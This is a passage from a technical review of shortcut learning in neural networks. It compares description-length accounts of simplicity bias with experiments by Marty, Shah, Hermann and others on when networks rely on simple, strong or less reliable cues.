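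They measured each cue separately by training networks on data with everything else shuffled. They also included the shorter, less accurate rules that a network learns from only some of the examples, such as one that responds to a few geometric features of the digits. The predicted switch is the training-set size at which the rule with the shortest total description length changes from one cue to the other. Each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, so they used small fully connected networks with two hidden layers and retrained them only at exponentially spaced training-set sizes.

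### Predicted and observed switches

To find out which cue a trained network was using, the researchers shuffled the colours among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell, then did the same with digit shapes and watermarks. In Scenario A, the observed switch is the training-set size at which shuffling shapes starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling colours does.

Marty and colleagues repeated this while varying the reliability of colour, the proportion of flipped labels and the number of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed sizes had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. The plotted points also lie near the line where the two sizes are equal, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

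The effects also went in the directions the formula implies. Networks abandoned colour sooner when it was less reliable, and abandoned digit shape sooner when more labels were flipped. They took longer to adopt the watermark when there were more patterns to learn. (In one caption the researchers write that greater complexity brings the switch earlier, but their equation and main text imply the opposite, since a longer rule needs more examples to repay its length.)

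The formula also suggests that changing the mix of examples can be more effective than adding more. In the table above, reducing colour's reliability from 90% to 75% halves the number of examples needed. *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias* similarly reports that enlarging the training set was less effective against simplicity bias than balancing the groups within it.

The networks switched gradually from colour to digit shape, whereas the ideal learner switches all at once. Its switch is abrupt because Marty and colleagues considered only rules that rely on separate cues. They suggest that near the switch, a hybrid rule that has partly learned the digits and still uses colour somewhat may do better than either rule alone.

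A hybrid rule that uses both colour and shape can remain the better choice well after the switch. In the 90% and 98% example, if the cues err independently, the hybrid needs 0.093 bits per label, against 0.141 for shape alone. Over 6,100 examples this saves about 300 bits, which is probably more than it takes to add something as simple as colour to the rule. When the cues disagree, the hybrid favours shape at odds of about 5 to 1, compared with 49 to 1 for shape alone. A learner can therefore remain somewhat sensitive to colour and still be making sound inferences. Marty and colleagues leave the case of several partly reliable cues to future work.

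### When more data does harm

In Scenario B, networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied mainly on digit shape. With more data, they switched to a rule based on colour and watermark. This rule is a shortcut because it works on images like the training images but fails when the watermarks change. Yet by the researchers' measure it is more complex than the intended rule, and a preference for simple rules had kept the networks from using it when they had less data.

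Marty and colleagues combine the two scenarios into a window of training-set sizes. The learner uses the simple shortcut below the window and the complex one above it. But they never observed the whole sequence in one experiment, because Scenario A had no watermarks and colour alone was useless in Scenario B.

Such a window need not exist. In the illustrative example, suppose a third rule combines colour with a watermark, is always right, and is 5,000 bits longer than the shape rule. It saves 0.141 bits per label compared with shape, so shape is the best choice only between 6,100 and about 35,000 examples. If the third rule were less than about 860 bits longer than the shape rule, the ideal learner would switch directly from colour to the third rule.

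The researchers point out that limiting the training set can therefore act as a form of regularisation. This would be awkward in practice, because the designers would need to know roughly where the window lies, and a smaller training set also makes the network worse at recognising digits. If they know about the watermark, they can randomise it instead, which removes the problem at any training set size.

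Scenario B still matters for deciding what to blame when a network learns a shortcut. In it, the simplicity prior favoured the intended rule, but the data overrode the prior, as they should under Bayes' rule when a longer rule predicts the labels well enough. The learner therefore made no error of inference. The designers wanted a network that ignored watermarks, but they trained it on data in which watermarks helped predict the labels.

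### How much of the agreement is built in

The prediction and the observation come from the same kind of network, trained in the same way. A network can't rely on digit shape until it has seen enough examples to learn it, so if colour takes few examples to learn and shape takes many, networks with small training sets will use colour regardless of the theory behind the formula.

We can make this more precise by working out what the prediction amounts to once half-learned rules are included. Let ℓ(n) be the loss of a network that has learned a single cue from n examples. Stopping at n gives a rule whose length is the area above ℓ(n) up to that point, and using it on N labels costs a further N × ℓ(n) bits. Provided the cue is as reliable in the original data as in the shuffled data, the total changes with n at the rate (N − n) × ℓ′(n), where ℓ′(n) is the slope of the learning curve. The slope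 is negative while the network is improving, so the total falls until n = N and rises afterwards. At n = N it equals

∫ ℓ(n) dn, from 0 to N

which is the loss the network accumulates while learning that cue from N examples. The predicted switch is therefore the size at which the accumulated loss for shape falls below the accumulated loss for colour. Everything in the prediction comes from two learning curves.

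A plainer hypothesis, based on the same curves, is that a network relies on whichever cue would give it the lower error at its current training-set size. This also implies that networks should stop using a less reliable colour cue sooner and take longer to start using a larger bank of watermarks. The main difference is that it predicts an earlier switch to shape, because accumulated loss also includes the early mistakes made while learning shape. We cannot use the correlation of 0.976 to choose between the hypotheses without a matching figure for the plainer one.

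As with Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts, the agreement is still not trivial, because a network offered both cues could have switched far from the predicted size or never switched. In other experiments, networks keep using a simple cue long after a better one is available.

Theoretical work clarifies what kind of length the method measures. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the excess prequential loss is at least the description length of the trained weights in a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the weights the training algorithm produces most often. The proof assumes, roughly, that the network fits its training labels closely without simply memorising them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also describes prequential code length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. Measuring length this way comes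 close to defining "simple" as "what networks tend to learn". Marty and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the measure depends on the learning algorithm, which can contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task.

The subtraction that isolates the rule is also only a heuristic. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that both quantities are upper limits on the true lengths, so their difference need not be an upper limit on anything. The paper compares the resulting prequential estimate with one from a stricter code, in which one network learns from artificial examples generated by another. On the datasets tested, the prequential estimate was typically several times larger, though the two correlated well. If the same were true of the digits and colours, an ideal learner using the stricter lengths would switch from colour to shape with a training set several times smaller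 than the networks needed.

Measuring simplicity by program length in an ordinary programming language might even reverse the order of the rules in Scenario B. A program can list the 50 watermarks of one environment in 1,600 bits, treat any other pattern as belonging to the second environment, and then read off the colour. Recognising handwritten digits probably takes a longer program. In one encoding that Blier and Ollivier discuss, a network that classifies 90% of MNIST digits correctly takes more than 9,000 bits. A learner that ranked rules by program length might therefore adopt the watermark early and never use digit shape. Simplicity protected these networks only in the sense that they learned random patterns slowly.

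### "Not a failure of the learner"

Marty and colleagues write that it is "not a failure of the learner" to settle on the most compact explanation when there is little data. They argue this about memorisation, which is rational when there are too few examples to justify the length of any structured rule, but the same reasoning applies to the choice of colour in Scenario A. A learner that measures length as the network does and has fewer than N* examples would be wrong to choose shape.

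This defence differs from the one available in a tie. A quarter of the images in Scenario A contradict the colour rule, so the data contain evidence for shape, but a small training set has too little of it. The designers can therefore fix the problem by collecting more images of the same kind.

The defence depends on accepting the network's measure of a rule's length. A learner for which digit shape was a shorter rule would switch from colour to shape earlier on the same data, and one can reasonably object that a small fully connected network is badly suited to images. Its architecture doesn't encode the relation between neighbouring pixels, so it has to learn from examples much of what makes a digit recognisable.

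### Pretraining changes which rules are short

Pretraining a network on a large general dataset before the task of interest is one way to change the measure. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network exposed to diverse environments has already learned much of the structure that the intended rule needs, so only the remainder counts towards the rule's length on the new task. If pretraining reduced the gap between shape and colour from 2,000 bits to 200 in the earlier example, N* would fall from about 6,100 to about 610. The effect resembles adding a command for recognising shapes to a programming language.

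Earlier work on language models supports the general idea. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a pretrained model sometimes relies on a weak feature when its internal representations contain a better one. They proposed that the model's choice can be predicted from how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the new training data provide. These two factors correspond roughly to the rule's length and the bits it saves.

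For image models, the evidence that pretraining helps is less encouraging. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint was correlated with the label in training but not in the test. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on the tinted images and compared them with a transformer trained from scratch. At the same accuracy on ordinary test images, the pretrained models did hardly any better when the tint was no longer informative. Pretraining did help when the test images were new in some way, such as having a tint that never appeared in training or being upside down.

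They explain this with a theorem about a simple linear classifier. Once the classifier is fully trained, the training data alone determine how it treats the kinds of input they cover. The starting weights, which come from pretraining, affect only the directions in which the training data do not vary. The theorem assumes training reaches the best possible fit, so it leaves out the trade-off between fit and length that matters in small training sets.

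These results don't refute the suggestion about pretraining, which concerns how many examples a network needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared models at equal accuracy, so a pretrained model that reached that accuracy with far fewer images would not count as more robust. However short the intended rule for recognising the object becomes, the best-fitting rule still uses both the object and the tint if the tint provides information about the label that the object doesn't.

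Another of their experiments fits the suggestion better. They took a pretrained model and trained it to classify hair colour using only 64 photographs, chosen to remove the bias in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. This model was more robust than one trained on all of CelebA. Pretraining may have made the intended rule so short that 64 examples were enough to learn it, once the shortcut no longer predicted hair colour in those examples.

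## A simple feature kept although it predicts less well

Marty and colleagues' networks stopped using colour at roughly the point where digit shape's better predictions made up for its longer description. Six years earlier, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported networks that did not switch. They kept using a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and did not use 49 other features that were always right. This could be an error of inference, unlike choosing between cues that predict equally well.

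### Lines and slabs

Most of their datasets consist of points with 50 coordinates, and each coordinate is one feature. In a linear feature, the positive class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the negative class has values between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at zero separates them. In a k-slab feature, the classes occupy k alternating intervals. With three slabs, the negative points lie in the middle and the positive points on either side, so separating them takes two thresholds. Five slabs take four, and seven take six. The researchers then rotate each dataset at random, so a network has to find each feature as a direction in a 50-dimensional space.

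Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece and a k-slab feature needs k − 1. Unlike Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts, these numbers don't depend on training a network.

### Ties first

Like Marty and colleagues, the researchers shuffled features' values among the test points to find out which features a network used. One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any one of which was enough to label every point correctly. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect.

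Another dataset had one 5-slab feature and 49 features with 7 slabs each, and this time the networks relied entirely on the 5-slab feature. So they could learn 5-slab features, but did so only when nothing simpler was available.

The researchers also made images that joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 vehicles, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, as Benoit and colleagues later did. Four standard convolutional networks trained on 50,000 such images relied only on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it had no other information to use.

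In all of these experiments, a simplicity prior favours the feature that the networks chose. Shah and colleagues also criticise the networks for staying just as confident when the shuffled slabs contradicted the linear feature. But near-certainty is justified under this prior if each threshold takes 10 bits to state. A 5-slab rule is then 30 bits longer than the linear rule, so the odds in favour of the linear rule are about a billion to one. Against all 49 slab rules together, they are still about 20 million to one.

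Their own standard is the margin, the distance between the points and the decision boundary. A classifier that averaged all the features would have a much larger margin and be harder to fool by slightly changing one feature. That is a good reason to want one, but the training labels don't favour it.

### A theorem about the first few steps

Shah and colleagues prove a version of the tie result for networks with one hidden layer. Their data have a linear feature with values 1 and −1, a 3-slab feature that is 0 for the negative class and either 1 or −1 for the positive class, and d − 2 coordinates of noise. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and trains only the hidden layer. After a fixed number of steps, the network almost certainly misclassifies very few new points. Its weights on the slab feature have hardly changed by then, and its weights on the linear feature are larger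 by a factor of roughly √d.

This happens because the slab feature averages zero in both classes. The gradient for a small slab weight is therefore close to zero, whereas the gradient for the linear weight has a consistent direction from the first step. This explanation does not depend on the length of either rule, which suggests that the networks' bias toward the linear feature may come from gradient descent and not from a prior over rules.

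The theorem applies only to extremely large d. According to NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review of the paper, a summary of the referees' opinions, the proof needs d to exceed e^6400, a number with nearly 2,800 digits, even with an unrealistically large step size. The published theorem includes this requirement only implicitly, as a minimum step size.

### A noisy feature against perfect ones

To test the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, the researchers made the linear feature less reliable by spreading a fraction p of the points evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of class. The best threshold gets half of these points right by chance, so the feature allows an accuracy of 1 − p/2, or 95% for the p = 0.1 they used. (The meta-review gives 90%, perhaps because it counts every noisy point as an error.) The other 49 coordinates were 7-slab features, each of which is enough for 100% accuracy.

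They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 points. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the combination that did best on separate validation data.

| Hidden layers × units | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with slabs shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
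| 1 × 200 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| 1 × 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| 2 × 100 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 2 × 200 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| 2 × 300 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 94.6% |

Shuffling the linear feature reduced every network's accuracy to about 50%. When the linear feature was removed from the data, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs from 40,000 points and reached about 100% test accuracy. So neither network size nor the amount of data had prevented the original networks from learning the better rule.

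Although the networks preferred a simple feature, the functions they learned were not simple. Their training accuracies are above 95%, which no rule based on the noisy feature alone can achieve, so they must have memorised individual points. In the second row of the table, about 80 of the 40,000 training points remained misclassified. If all 80 were among the 4,000 or so noisy points, the network's weights had to store more than 3,000 bits about the labels of particular points.

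### Counting the bits

Whether the networks should have switched depends on how much longer the slab rule's description is. Suppose we encode the direction of the feature first, then each threshold to a precision of 10 bits. The direction takes about as many bits for either rule, because the gaps between the slabs are as wide as the gap in the original linear feature.

The noisy feature is more useful than its 95% accuracy suggests, because its errors all fall within one band of values. A rule with two thresholds can mark off this band, give both labels equal probability inside it, and predict with certainty elsewhere. Encoding the labels then takes one bit for each point in the band and none for the rest, or 0.1 bits per label on average. A rule with one threshold and 95% confidence everywhere would need 0.29 bits per label. The 7-slab rule has six thresholds and needs no bits for the labels.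 It is 40 bits longer than the two-threshold rule but saves 0.1 bits per label, so by the crossover formula it becomes the better choice after 400 examples.

The networks had 40,000 training examples, so the linear rule leaves about 4,000 bits of labels to encode. Keeping it makes sense only if the slab rule is more than 4,000 bits longer. Ten bits is more than enough to specify each threshold, since any value within the right gap works equally well, so the slab rule is not that much longer. For a learner that measures rules by program length, relying on the linear feature was a clear error of inference.

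### How long is a slab rule for a network?

A defender of the networks could reply that slabs are much more complex when measured by the hidden units a network needs to represent them. In their response to the referees, Shah and colleagues pointed out that the number of linear pieces equals the number of hidden units that a one-layer network needs to fit the data perfectly. By that count, a 7-slab rule needs five more units than a linear one. Each unit has 50 input weights, an offset and an output weight. At 10 bits per number, five units take 2,600 bits, and a learner should switch to the slabs after about 26,000 examples. At 16 bits per number, it should switch after 41,600, slightly more than the networks had. This code is wasteful because it describes the same direction six times, but it shows that the verdict can depend on how complexity is measured.

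Marty and colleagues' measure also doesn't settle whether the linear feature is the right choice. By that measure, a slab rule is M bits long if a network guesses on M examples before mastering it. The slab rule then becomes the better choice at roughly 10 × M examples, so with 40,000 examples the linear feature is still better if M is above 4,000. The paper gives no learning curve from which to read M. In another of its experiments, 6,000 points were enough for a network to learn 7-slab features, but those data had only 20 dimensions and wider gaps between the slabs.

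Shah and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that SGD (stochastic gradient descent) quickly learns slabs with k of 5 or 7, although earlier work had shown that gradient-based methods fail on features of this kind when k is large. The slabs were therefore learnable, but this doesn't show that they were short in the relevant sense, which depends on the number of examples rather than on training time.

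A larger training set would settle the matter. Since 40,000 points were enough to learn the slabs, the slab rule can't be much longer than 40,000 bits by Marty and colleagues' measure. A network that still relied on the linear feature with well over 400,000 points would be making an error even by that measure.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical result for unlimited data in a setting inspired by the slabs, where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but the paper proves that gradient descent with very small steps learns a straight one. A simplified form of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, learns a bent boundary that makes fewer errors under certain conditions. With unlimited data, no finite difference in length can justify the rule that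 makes more errors.

However, the proof uses a linear loss, which keeps falling as outputs grow, even for points the network already classifies correctly, so minimising it is not the same as finding the most probable labels. With an ordinary loss and 5,000 points, one method again learned a straight boundary and the other a bent one, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

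### Data built to make networks fail

The referees mostly liked the experiments but thought the paper claimed too much. In the NeurIPS reviews (2020), one referee objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a learner biased towards simplicity will fail, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The same referee saw no justification for measuring simplicity by the number of linear pieces, and asked whether MNIST is really simpler than CIFAR-10. The meta-reviewer added that the paper has no evidence of harm on natural images, where it isn't clear what counts as a feature.

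Shah and colleagues replied that they had modelled their datasets on failures others had observed with real data, not searched for a worst case. They also reported that a linear classifier gets 99.9% of the digits right but only 68.9% of the vehicles. They agreed to limit their claims to the datasets they had tested.

The no-free-lunch objection applies more strongly to the ties than to the trade-off. Any preference will pick the wrong rule in some tie, because the data cannot correct it. In the trade-off, the data favoured the slabs, and a learner that prefers short programs would have used them after a few hundred examples. Misleading such a learner with 40,000 points would require a true rule thousands of bits long. The referee is still right that the experiment does not show how often networks make this error outside the laboratory.

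The meta-reviewer also asked whether the effect requires many complex features. It does not when the simple and complex features predict equally well, since networks still relied only on the linear feature when the alternative was a single 7-slab feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), which two of the original researchers later helped write, acknowledges that the lack of a general definition of a feature had confined such work to partly artificial data. It defines features for networks with one hidden layer.

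### Digits that are sometimes wrong

Later researchers have mostly worked with the digits and vehicles, and the tie result holds up well. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated it with a four-layer fully connected network, which relied entirely on the digits. He then trained a series of new networks on the same images, each time blocking the directions in weight space that the earlier networks had used most. The later networks depended heavily on the vehicles.

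*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports experiments on images containing a digit and a vehicle. The vehicle always matched the label, while the digit matched it 100%, 99% or 95% of the time. Networks relied on the digit alone at 100%, but at 99% and 95% they also learned to recognise the vehicles. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal activity could identify the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone.

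This result may differ from the slab result because a linear classifier can get 68.9% of the vehicles right. Gradient descent can therefore make progress on the vehicles from the first step, which it can't do on a slab feature.

A network can learn a feature without using it in its predictions. With digits that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, Vasudeva and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by digit and vehicle and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Networks trained with SGD scored 0.81%, so they almost always followed the digit when it conflicted with the vehicle. Those trained with Adam scored 14.17%. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, on data in which digit and vehicle were unrelated, the scores rose to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam.

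A score of 0.81% is hard to defend as sound inference if the networks could recognise vehicles about as well as GoogLeNet. When a digit that is right 95% of the time disagrees with a vehicle classifier that is right 95.4% of the time, the two are about equally likely to be right, so a learner that weighed them properly would follow the vehicle in about half of the conflicts. These networks had learned the better feature and gave it far too little weight.

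The number of linear pieces does not always predict which feature a network will use. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a linear feature competed with a nonlinear one, and the researchers varied the linear feature's direction in the input space. The network used only the linear feature when that feature lay along a direction to which the architecture was sensitive. It relied more and more on the nonlinear feature as the researchers moved the linear one towards directions that the architecture handled poorly, although the linear feature was still simpler by Shah and colleagues' definition.

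## A stronger signal preferred to a more reliable one

Shah and colleagues' slabs were more reliable than the linear feature but also more complicated, so one could defend the networks by pointing to the extra complexity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested two cues for which this defence is much weaker. The cues had the same form, and a single linear threshold could read either one. They differed only in how reliable they were and how strong their signal was in the input.

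### Reliability and strength, varied separately

In the synthetic data, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the more reliable "core" cue. Each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one class and on −μ for the other, so its sign can be used to predict the label. A cue's predictivity is how often this prediction is right. It rises with μ, from 85% at μ = 1.036 to 90% at μ = 1.282.

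The network receives 100 coordinates instead of the two numbers. To produce them, the researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor, place it along its own random direction in the 100-dimensional space, and add the results. Amplification represents anything that makes a cue stronger without making it more informative, such as repeating it across many pixels. It raises the cue's availability, but even a factor of 64 does not change how often the cue's sign matches the label.

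As with colour and digit shape, a sound learner may give the less reliable cue some weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given the two numbers. For these bell curves, the optimal classifier uses a weighted sum of the numbers. They test both classifiers on a grid of 900 combinations and give each a reliance score, which is −1 if it follows only the core cue and 1 if it follows only the shortcut. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

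Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6, so the cues tended to be wrong on the same examples and the shortcut added little to the core cue. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core cue. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time, hardly better than the core cue alone, and its reliance score is about −0.67.

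### Amplifying the shortcut 64 times

The researchers trained fully connected networks on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When both cues were 90% reliable, the networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was only 85% reliable but 64 times stronger, they still relied on it more than the optimal classifier did.

A network can over-rely on one cue in this sense without ignoring the better one. One network that the researchers plot had a bias of 0.53, which in the 85% setting would mean a reliance score of about −0.14, close to equal use of the two cues. Equal use lowers accuracy on ordinary test data only slightly, from 90.7% to 90.0%, and is a much smaller mistake than ignoring the slabs, as other networks did.

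The bias grew as the researchers added layers, and it also depended on the type of hidden unit. A linear unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, while a ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero. Networks with one hidden layer of linear units were nearly unbiased across a range of amplifications and reliabilities, but those with ReLU or tanh units were not. The linear networks show that 3,200 examples contain enough information to weigh the cues almost correctly.

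In another experiment, both cues had the same amplitude, but the researchers passed them through random nonlinear networks before combining them. A cue's nesting was the number of layers it passed through. Trained networks preferred the cue with less nesting, even when that cue was somewhat less reliable. Undoing extra layers probably takes a longer program, so a preference for short programs could explain this result, but it less easily explains the effect of amplification.

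### Large circles and watery backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues then drew the two numbers as shapes, with a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core cue. They coloured each shape according to its number and placed the shapes at random without overlap. When both were 90% reliable, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if it was less reliable. Wolff and Wolff had found the same bias towards large features when the large and small features both identified the class.

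For more natural images, the researchers used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They kept the bird 99% reliable as a cue and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on test images where bird and background conflicted fell steeply, and by much more than the optimal classifier's did. Portraits from CelebA gave a similar result when the task was to predict the label "attractive" and the other cue was a smile.

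The researchers could shift this reliance without changing how reliable either cue was. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all made networks classify more of the images in which the two cues conflicted by the bird. The same changes affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, though pretraining helped.

However, Waterbirds is weaker evidence of faulty inference than the synthetic data. The optimal classifier is given the type of bird and background in each image, while the network has to learn to recognise both from 1,200 images. If the background is right 95% of the time, as in the standard version of the dataset, and the cues err independently, adding the bird to a rule based on the background shortens the description of 1,200 labels by fewer than 300 bits. A rule that recognises waterbirds may well take more than 300 bits to describe.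 If so, a learner starting from scratch should keep using the background.

### When amplification outweighs reliability

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the problem mathematically, using the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a method that predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs. They calculated how much slightly rescaling each cue changes the network's output function, and took a larger change as a sign that the network relies more on that cue.

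Their Theorem 3 states that a linear network is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their amplifications. Theorem 4 covers networks with ReLU units. There the sensitivities agree up to the eighth derivative, and at the ninth their difference is a positive number multiplied by

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a cue's amplification and μ is the centre of its bell curve. The network is therefore more sensitive to cue 1 whenever a₁μ₁ is greater than a₂μ₂. Applied to the synthetic data, this means that a shortcut with a reliability of 85% needs an amplification of more than 1.282 / 1.036, or about 1.24 times that of a 90% core cue. The table gives the threshold for other shortcuts.

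| Shortcut is right | μ | Amplification needed against a 90% core cue |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.036 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 0.674 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.253 | 5.1 |
| 51% | 0.025 | 51 |

The last row is suspect because it implies that a network would be more sensitive to a cue barely better than a coin toss than to one that is right 90% of the time. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and, more importantly, assumes that the spread of each bell curve is close to zero. In that limit, each class shrinks to a point and either cue alone predicts the label perfectly. Strictly, the theorem therefore applies only when the cues are equally predictive, with μ acting as a further amplification. The thresholds in the table, however, assume a standard deviation of 1.

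The researchers checked their approximations by simulating the exact ReLU kernel on 50 training examples and found the same pattern. But they used a standard deviation of 0.01 and centres at least 0.1 from zero, so both cues were still almost perfectly reliable. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of a small spread "somewhat risky" because the clusters in real datasets are not tight. The theorem suggests why nonlinear networks favour strong signals, but the evidence that strength can outweigh reliability comes from the experiments.

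### Why program length does not explain it

A program that reads an amplified cue is hardly any shorter than one that reads a weak cue. The inputs contain only the two cues, so a program can recover both from any two of the 100 coordinates by solving two equations. If one cue is 64 times stronger, the program needs about six more bits of precision to separate them, because 64 is 2^6.

In description-length terms, a rule that uses only the shortcut can read a single coordinate, in which the shortcut is much stronger than the core cue. Adding the core cue takes about 20 more bits to specify a second coordinate and the ratio in which to combine the two. In the 85% setting, this saves about 0.17 bits per label, which makes up for the added length after about 120 examples and saves about 540 bits over the full training set. A rule that relies equally on both cues is no shorter than the optimal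 rule, because only the ratio differs, and it needs about 75 more bits to encode the 3,200 labels. For a learner that measures rules by program length, the networks' over-reliance on the shortcut was an error of inference.

The same holds for the images, since a program that reads the colour of a circle need not change much when the circle grows. Whether availability differs from simplicity depends on how one measures availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts Hermann and colleagues' definitions but notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. Its features are parities, which depend on whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. It measures availability by the length of the string, so a more available feature is also a shorter one.

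### A prior that favours small weights

One could defend the networks by arguing that they have a different measure of simplicity, in which a function is simple if small weights can produce it. A network needs a larger weight to give a weak signal the same influence as a strong one, and weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. Musat (2026) explains in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that such a penalty can be interpreted as a Gaussian prior on the weights, in which a weight is less probable the further it is from zero.

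Under such a prior, a model that uses the core cue can take many more bits to encode. Suppose the shortcut has an amplitude of 1, the core cue has an amplitude of 1/64, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 1 takes 0.7 bits more to encode than a weight of zero, and a weight of 64 takes about 2,950 bits more. If using the core cue saves 0.17 bits per label, it takes more than 17,000 examples to justify the larger weight. A learner with this prior and 3,200 examples would be right to depend mainly on the shortcut.

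Anyone who makes this reply must give up the claim that the networks preferred a shorter rule, and the reply's measure of simplicity depends on the units of the input. If the core cue has an amplitude of 1 and the shortcut an amplitude of 64, the ratio between them is the same, but the weight on the core cue takes less than one bit to encode and the argument for the shortcut no longer holds. The designers could also remove the preference by rescaling the cues to equal strength, without changing the labels or the information in the inputs. A prior that favours strong signals helps only if strong signals tend to be the right ones to use. That may often be true of noisy measurements, but the synthetic inputs had no such noise.

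Some researchers argue that small weights and short descriptions amount to the same thing. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) approximates a network's Kolmogorov complexity by the entropy of its weights, and points out that if the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, reducing this entropy also reduces the sum of their squares. But entropy grows only with the logarithm of the weights' spread. Making the weights 64 times larger adds six bits of entropy per weight, far fewer than the 2,950 bits that the Gaussian prior adds for one weight.

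Musat proves a closer connection for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights limited to a fixed set of values. As functions become more complex, the smallest penalty with which such a network can compute a function approaches a fixed multiple of K / log K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This does not help the defender much, because a looped network can amplify a weak signal 64-fold by doubling it six times, which should require only a small penalty if the smallest penalty tracks program length. The result also covers only the best possible weights, and Musat considers it unlikely that a Gaussian prior over weights matches a prior over programs.

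Hermann and colleagues list no weight decay among the settings for their synthetic experiments, so any preference for small weights there would have to come from the training process. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* holds that the standard objective creates such a preference by favouring wide margins. It argues that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn the better cue later. It also finds that networks rely on the shortcut even when the other cue predicts the label perfectly. Lim and colleagues report that networks still prefer the shortcut when a training method limits the margin, so wide margins cannot be the only cause.

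### Regularisation and the spurious cue

The linear networks seem to be a problem for the small-weights explanation. They too need larger weights to use a weaker signal, yet they were nearly unbiased. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, offer a possible answer. They study linear regression with an explicit penalty, where the learner minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

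and λ sets the strength of the penalty, or regularisation. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water behind it. The label depends only on the core part and some noise, so a learner that knew the true weights would ignore the water. To measure reliance, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the water, and calculate how strongly the output still varies with the original label.

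Without a penalty, and with more examples than input coordinates, reliance on the spurious part is zero on average. It rises as λ increases from zero, then falls again because a very strong penalty pushes all outputs towards zero. For a given λ, reliance also depends on the data. Their upper bound on it is higher when the core and spurious parts are more strongly correlated, or when the spurious part has a large top eigenvalue, meaning that much of its variation lies along one direction. They interpret such a cue as simple because its pixels vary together consistently.

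One experiment tested the effect of the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) by adding random noise to everything outside the central square of photographs of boats and trucks. The noise spread the background's variation over more directions, and the model relied less on the background. But the noise must also have made the background less informative, so the test does not isolate the effect of the spectrum.

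Nonlinear networks behaved differently. A two-layer ReLU network continued to rely on the spurious cue even when λ was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this using a simpler model, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer learns. They prove that when this model is very wide, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty, even if λ is zero. The strength of this hidden penalty is approximately

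r × (number of input coordinates) / (number of examples)

where r compares the nonlinear part of the activation function with its linear part. In their simulations, tanh units gave an effective λ of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious cue. Units that were almost linear gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

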